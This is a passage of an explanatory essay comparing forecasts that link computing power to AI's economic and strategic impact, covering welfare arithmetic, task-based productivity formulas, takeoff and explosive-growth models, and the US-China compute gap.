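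The same arithmetic applies to phone prices. If a buyer with an income of $2,000 a year pays $40 more for a phone, and that $40 goes to a memory company shareholder with an income of $200,000, no money is lost overall. But the buyer's utility falls by about 0.02, while the shareholder's rises by only 0.0002, about a hundredth as much.

The welfare gain from higher national output likewise depends on who receives it. Imagine an economy of ten people, nine of whom earn $50,000 while the tenth earns $550,000. Their incomes add up to $1 million. If AI raises this total by 10%, or $100,000, the gain could reach people in several ways:

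| Who receives the extra $100,000 | Average gain in utility | Percentage rise in everyone's income that would be equally good |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to the richest person | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| Everyone's income rises 10% | 0.095 | 10% |
| Everyone receives $10,000 | 0.166 | 18% |

GDP rises by the same amount in each row, but welfare rises about ten times as much in the last row as in the first. Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do all work ends up close to the first row, because almost all further income goes to the owners of compute.

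The logarithm also affects how welfare responds to further growth in compute. If the elasticity of income with respect to compute is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute raises income by 26% and adds 0.23 to utility. The second such increase adds more dollars than the first but the same utility. Expressing these gains as a percentage of utility would be meaningless because the utility scale, like Epoch AI's capability index, has an arbitrary zero. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would lower everyone's utility by 6.9 without making anyone worse off.

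Logarithmic utility is an assumption, and the value of an extra dollar may fall faster or slower than this as income rises. If that value were inversely proportional to the square of income, a dollar would be worth 2,500 times as much to the person with $2,000 as to the one with $100,000, instead of 50 times. The formula also covers only what people can buy, so it leaves out the loneliness that the ChatGPT trial measured. But when some of the people affected are poor, logarithmic utility is a much more plausible assumption than treating every dollar as equally valuable.

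## Forecasts that turn computing power into economic or strategic impact

Forecasts of AI's economic effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to total economic growth of more than 30% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compared the expectations of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Even if AI progressed extremely rapidly, respondents expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for just 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), so most of the disagreement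 may have other causes.

The forecasts differ in how they get from compute or capability to output. Some leave compute out and multiply an estimate of how many tasks AI affects by an estimate of how much it saves. Others assume that a given amount of compute automates a given share of work.

### Tasks multiplied by savings

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast the effect of AI on US total factor productivity with a short formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large:

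productivity gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of the cost

This is the cost-share rule applied to tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
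| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Aghion and Bunel use a more optimistic value than Acemoglu for every input, and the differences multiply. No single input accounts for the gap. If Acemoglu had used 60% for the share of exposed tasks and kept his other inputs, his result would have been 2%.

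The formula does not include compute, so a forecaster who expects compute to grow a millionfold has to decide separately how that growth would change each input. Acemoglu's 27% comes from early studies of call-centre work and writing, as Merali points out, so the forecast in effect holds AI at the level of the tools used in those studies. The formula also includes only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products.

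Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a more detailed version in a paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's labour tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios for 2030 raise that to 4%, 12% or 30%:

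| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows 15% a year by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also add capital. But the inputs for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Their model also does not separate compute from other capital, so readers cannot use it to estimate how much compute each scenario would take.

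They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about their expectations for AI. The median answers produce a result close to the middle scenario, which is evidence of public opinion more than of how AI will develop.

### Merali's projection of 20%

Merali put experimental results into Acemoglu's formula. The projection starts from the 81% gain in base earnings per minute among people with AI, and assumes that better models will cut the time per task by another 8% a year. After five years, the middle of the decade, people with AI would be 1.813 ÷ 0.92^5, or about 2.75, times as productive as people without it. That is a gain of 175%, so:

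0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

Replacing Acemoglu's 27% with 175% makes the result about 6.5 times as large. Merali also leaves out the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% for that share lowers the gain to 4.6%. Merali is right that the models are cheap, but a firm also has to pay to check the output, retrain staff and change its procedures.

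Two other choices roughly cancel each other out. Simple multiplication overstates such a large gain, and using powers instead gives 12%. But Merali also uses the middle of the decade to represent all of it. By year ten, people with AI would be more than four times as productive, and the calculation with powers would give about 18%.

The experimental inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The raw averages show a gain of 50% rather than 81%, and the 8% partly reflects the comparison with people who had no AI. The annual improvement was 10.7% for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks that required other software, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali's participants had no AI agents, so the 4.8% may be out of date.

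Growth in compute accounts for only about a quarter of the projected 20% gain in national productivity. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will grow about ten-million-fold in a decade. At Merali's estimate of a 6.3% gain for each tenfold increase, that would make people about 1.5 times as fast at tasks exposed to AI and raise national productivity by about 5%. Most of the projected 20% comes from better algorithms and from the gain that people already get from AI.

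### From effective compute to automated tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses compute to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seems plausible.

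If people raised effective compute about 3.2-fold a year without AI's help, they would close the gap in eight years. In the full model, AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and closing the gap takes a median of three years across many simulations.

The forecast depends on the figure of 10,000, which Davidson calls a guess, only weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology. The forecast is also about what AI could do. Davidson counts a task once automating it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Firms may take much longer, and the model leaves out such delays. Davidson notes that capabilities could grow explosively with little effect on GDP.

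Two forecasts of this kind underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute an AI as capable as a person would need, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. Cotra's median date for such an AI was around 2053, and Davidson's later model moved it to 2043. Both dates now look late to many people in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the two forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The main error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which grew about threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

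The correction cuts the time effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold from about seven years at the expected rate to less than four at the actual one. But the comparison tests only how fast effective compute grows. Nobody has measured what share of cognitive work each additional tenfold increase makes it possible to automate, so forecasts of how much automation more compute will bring are as uncertain as they were in 2023.

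### Epoch AI's model of the world economy

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, states that step as an equation. Once effective compute passes a threshold, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

share automated = f + (1 − f) × (tenfold increases since the threshold ÷ G)

Here f is the share of tasks automated at the start, and G is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the threshold and full automation. If f is 10% and G is 4, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5% of all tasks. Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is simple to work with, and users can set G to any value they find plausible. The value of f is the one that makes the model's spending on compute match actual spending.

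Developers use the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of workers on each task equals the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed for one worker's output. Their output adds to the economy, which can then invest in more compute.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

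Bottlenecks do not prevent rapid growth in *GATE* because the model automates tasks so quickly. It uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. By the bottleneck formula, if 30% of tasks become free and everyone who did them moves to the other 70%, output rises about 2.5-fold. That is growth of 20% a year if it happens over five years, but 3% a year, which would look like ordinary growth, if it takes thirty. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about 1.7-fold, or 11% a year over five years. These calculations leave out capital, but they show that the pace of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity.

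Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable assumptions. In one version, displaced workers cannot change tasks, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

The model's estimate of how much to invest in AI is harder to believe. It puts the best level for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. One possible error is its assumption that software can replace people at every task, since much physical work would also need robots. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

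### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century.

One of their arguments concerns returns to scale. In their model, output is A × K^β, where K includes machines and AI workers, and A is the productivity that comes from new ideas. They cite an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If AI can do both production and research, an economy can double all its inputs by investing, and output grows by a factor of:

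2^(β + 0.32)

This comes to 2.5 when β is 1. The extra output pays for even more AI, so growth keeps accelerating. Growth accelerates as long as β exceeds only 0.68. If land, energy or something else that people cannot quickly expand pushed β below that, doubling the inputs would produce less than double the output, and growth would not accelerate.

Another argument relies on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculate that this much computing cost about $15,000 in 2023. In a model without any new ideas, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

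cost per AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

If each AI worker costs $15,000, investing 20% of output is enough, which many countries already do. But if AI needs ten times as much compute to do a person's job, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites are ten to a thousand times higher than the one used here. At the recent improvement of 49% a year, cheaper chips would make up a tenfold difference in about six years.

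Epoch AI adds a reason why AI might have increasing returns even without new ideas. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Twice as many copies do twice as much work. More training also lets a model reach the same performance with less computation per answer. Together these give:

output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around one, with considerable uncertainty. If so, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, an elasticity of two.

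This output is a quantity of AI work at fixed prices, so its value would probably grow more slowly. Training compute can also substitute for inference compute, and vice versa, only over a limited range, usually a few orders of magnitude. For any particular task, more training eventually stops helping.

### Objections and replies

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) responds to Erdil and Besiroglu and to an earlier report by Davidson. According to the essay, AI will speed up economic growth, perhaps dramatically, but growth probably could not stay at 30% a year.

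The essay's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu already account for this, because their figure of 0.32 comes from research showing that each new idea takes more and more effort. The essay in effect replies that this figure will drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Neither side has data on an economy with billions of AI researchers, so both are extrapolating.

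The essay also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not extend to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and not every idea for making pizza helps with hamburgers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly with a model of several research sectors that help one another. Growth explodes if the feedback between sectors and the extra research funded by higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation proceeds fast enough.

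Anton Korinek, who co-wrote that study, also led the Anthropic Institute's three-scenario study, in which faster innovation adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. The results differ because the scenario model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and treats physical tasks such as laboratory work as a bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues say the model probably underestimates the effect on innovation. Which result is closer to the truth depends largely on how much research can be done by software alone, without a laboratory.

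The Foundation for American Innovation questions what such growth would be for. People have 24 hours a day in which to enjoy things, and a planet made of diamond would be worth little if diamonds were as common as sand. GDP could still grow rapidly because it includes investment. An economy could grow 30% a year for a while by building data centres and factories, even if nobody consumed more. But these points are a good reason not to assume that welfare would grow as fast as output.

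### One tenfold increase in compute

At recent rates, the compute used for frontier training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months. If AI is involved in a fifth of the economy's work and all the compute behind it grows tenfold, the effect on national output depends on AI's role.

If people do the work with AI's help, Merali's estimate implies that they complete 6.3% more tasks an hour. With labour making up 57% of the cost, output is multiplied by:

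1.063^(0.2 × 0.57) ≈ 1.007

If AI does that fifth of the work itself, the amount of such work can grow tenfold, but the other four-fifths does not change. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (0.2/10 + 0.8) ≈ 1.22

If AI can do every kind of work, compute adds to labour, as in Restrepo's model. AI does a fifth of all work when the available compute is a quarter of what it would take to reproduce everyone's work. Output is then multiplied by:

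(10 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 2.8

| Role of AI | Effect of the first tenfold increase | Effect of a second | Elasticity for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people work faster | 0.7% more output | 0.7% more | 0.003 |
| Does a fifth of tasks, with bottlenecks | 22% more | 2% more | 0.09 |
| Can do any task | 2.8 times as much | 7.4 times as much | 0.45 |

The increase in compute is the same in every row, yet the first effect is within the normal error of GDP statistics and the last would more than double output in a year and a half. If more training also made each calculation ten times as productive, as Epoch AI's argument implies when c equals one, output in the last case would rise about 21-fold.

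The figures in the last two rows are larger than they would be today because of the assumption that AI already does a fifth of the work. In 2025, the US had less than a three-hundredth of the compute needed, in Restrepo's model, to reproduce everyone's work. A tenfold increase from that level would raise output by only about 3% even if AI could do any task, so the gains from full substitution would look small at first.

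The share of spending that goes to computing gives an earlier indication of which case applies. After the first tenfold increase in computing power, compute's share of costs falls from 20% to about 2% in the bottleneck case, but rises to 71% if AI can do any task. Epoch AI put US spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP in early 2025, compared with about 60% for labour. The previous peak for computing was about 1%, around 2000. If AI can replace workers generally, computing's share should keep rising well past that.

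### Strategic impact

Strategic impact is a change in what one country or group can do to another, or can prevent another from doing. Economic models do not measure it, because they measure output and welfare, which depend on how much everyone has rather than on who has more. If two rival armies both use AI to cut the cost of their supply convoys by 20%, both save money and neither gains an advantage. If only one army can use AI to read the other's coded messages, it could gain an enormous advantage without saving any money.

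Thresholds matter here as well. Suppose that breaking into a power grid would take an expert 100 hours. An AI that can only complete tasks of up to 80 hours would fail, but one that can complete 120-hour tasks might succeed. That improvement might add almost nothing to GDP, and it might not help the attacker either if the grid's operator has already used a similar AI to find and repair the weakness.

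Compute-based forecasts do not include this step. Davidson says the takeoff model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will surpass people at persuasion or deception. Such abilities may well improve as compute grows, but the model does not estimate how much compute they require.

### A compute gap and a time lag

People often use compute as a measure of national advantage in AI. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026). These comparisons suggest gaps of very different sizes because the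 first measures the capacity of individual data centres and the second measures how far models lag in time.

The 7% figure compares two buildings, not the two countries' total compute. A country with many medium-sized sites could have more compute than a country with one giant site. The figure also doesn't show how much compute either country's developers used for their best models, since they may train a model across several sites, rent chips abroad, or use much of their capacity to serve customers.

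Even a true ratio of training compute would not give the lag in time. Suppose that a follower has 7% of the leader's compute, a gap of about 14-fold. The follower can match the leader's current model once better algorithms and its own new chips have together made up that factor of 14. The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that for developers catching up with an existing model it falls 16-fold to 60-fold. The lag then depends on which rate is right:

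| Annual fall in compute needed | Lag if the follower's compute stays constant | Lag if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 29 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 6 months |

The higher rates may be exaggerated. A commenter on the post objected that they depend mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match these models with much less compute. But a follower can also catch up this way in practice. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 performed as well as Llama 3 405B or better.

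The size of a lag also doesn't reveal the difference in compute. A six-month lag could mean that the follower has nearly as much compute as the leader, or that it has far less but learns quickly from published methods and the leader's models. It could also mean that the follower puts most of its compute into one model, while the leader divides its compute among many projects.

A country whose best model lags only slightly behind another's may still be able to do far less with it. If two countries have equally good models but one has 14 times as much compute to run them, it can search 14 times as much software for weaknesses in a day. That advantage would matter a great deal in a race to find flaws across millions of programs, but much less in designing a single weapon, where one good answer is enough.

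The strategic importance of a lag also varies. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a follower six months behind can finish tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. This gap is decisive if an important threshold lies between the two and the leader can do something irreversible within six months. The lag may hardly matter if the leader can do nothing lasting in that time, or if the follower can already deter an attack.

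### What slow growth says about strategic effects

Slow GDP growth is weak evidence that AI has little strategic effect, because most strategic uses would barely change GDP. National accounts generally value military and intelligence services at what they cost to provide. If an intelligence agency spends $1 billion on AI and learns ten times as many secrets, its measured output rises with the spending, regardless of what the secrets are worth. In 1945, the United States became the only country with atomic bombs, which changed the balance of power but did not make the country noticeably more productive.

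A national productivity gain also requires millions of firms to change how they work, while a strategic gain may require only one agency or laboratory to use a model well. A team of hackers, for example, may not face the bottlenecks that slow adoption in a hospital or law firm.

Suppose that before seeing the growth figures, someone thinks AI is equally likely to have large or small strategic effects. If slow growth is 90% likely when the effects are small and 75% likely when they are large, observing slow growth lowers the probability of large effects only from 50% to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but any two likelihoods that are similar to each other would also change the probability only slightly.

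None of this is evidence that the strategic effects are large. A country can own many chips and gain no advantage, just as a firm can buy computers and become no more productive. More direct evidence would come from tests of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how long a lead lasts before rivals catch up, and how much a country could do with AI during that time. Economic growth matters more in a long contest, because income from AI helps pay for the next generation of chips. If customers stopped finding AI worth its price, the country that relied most on private investment could lose its lead in compute.
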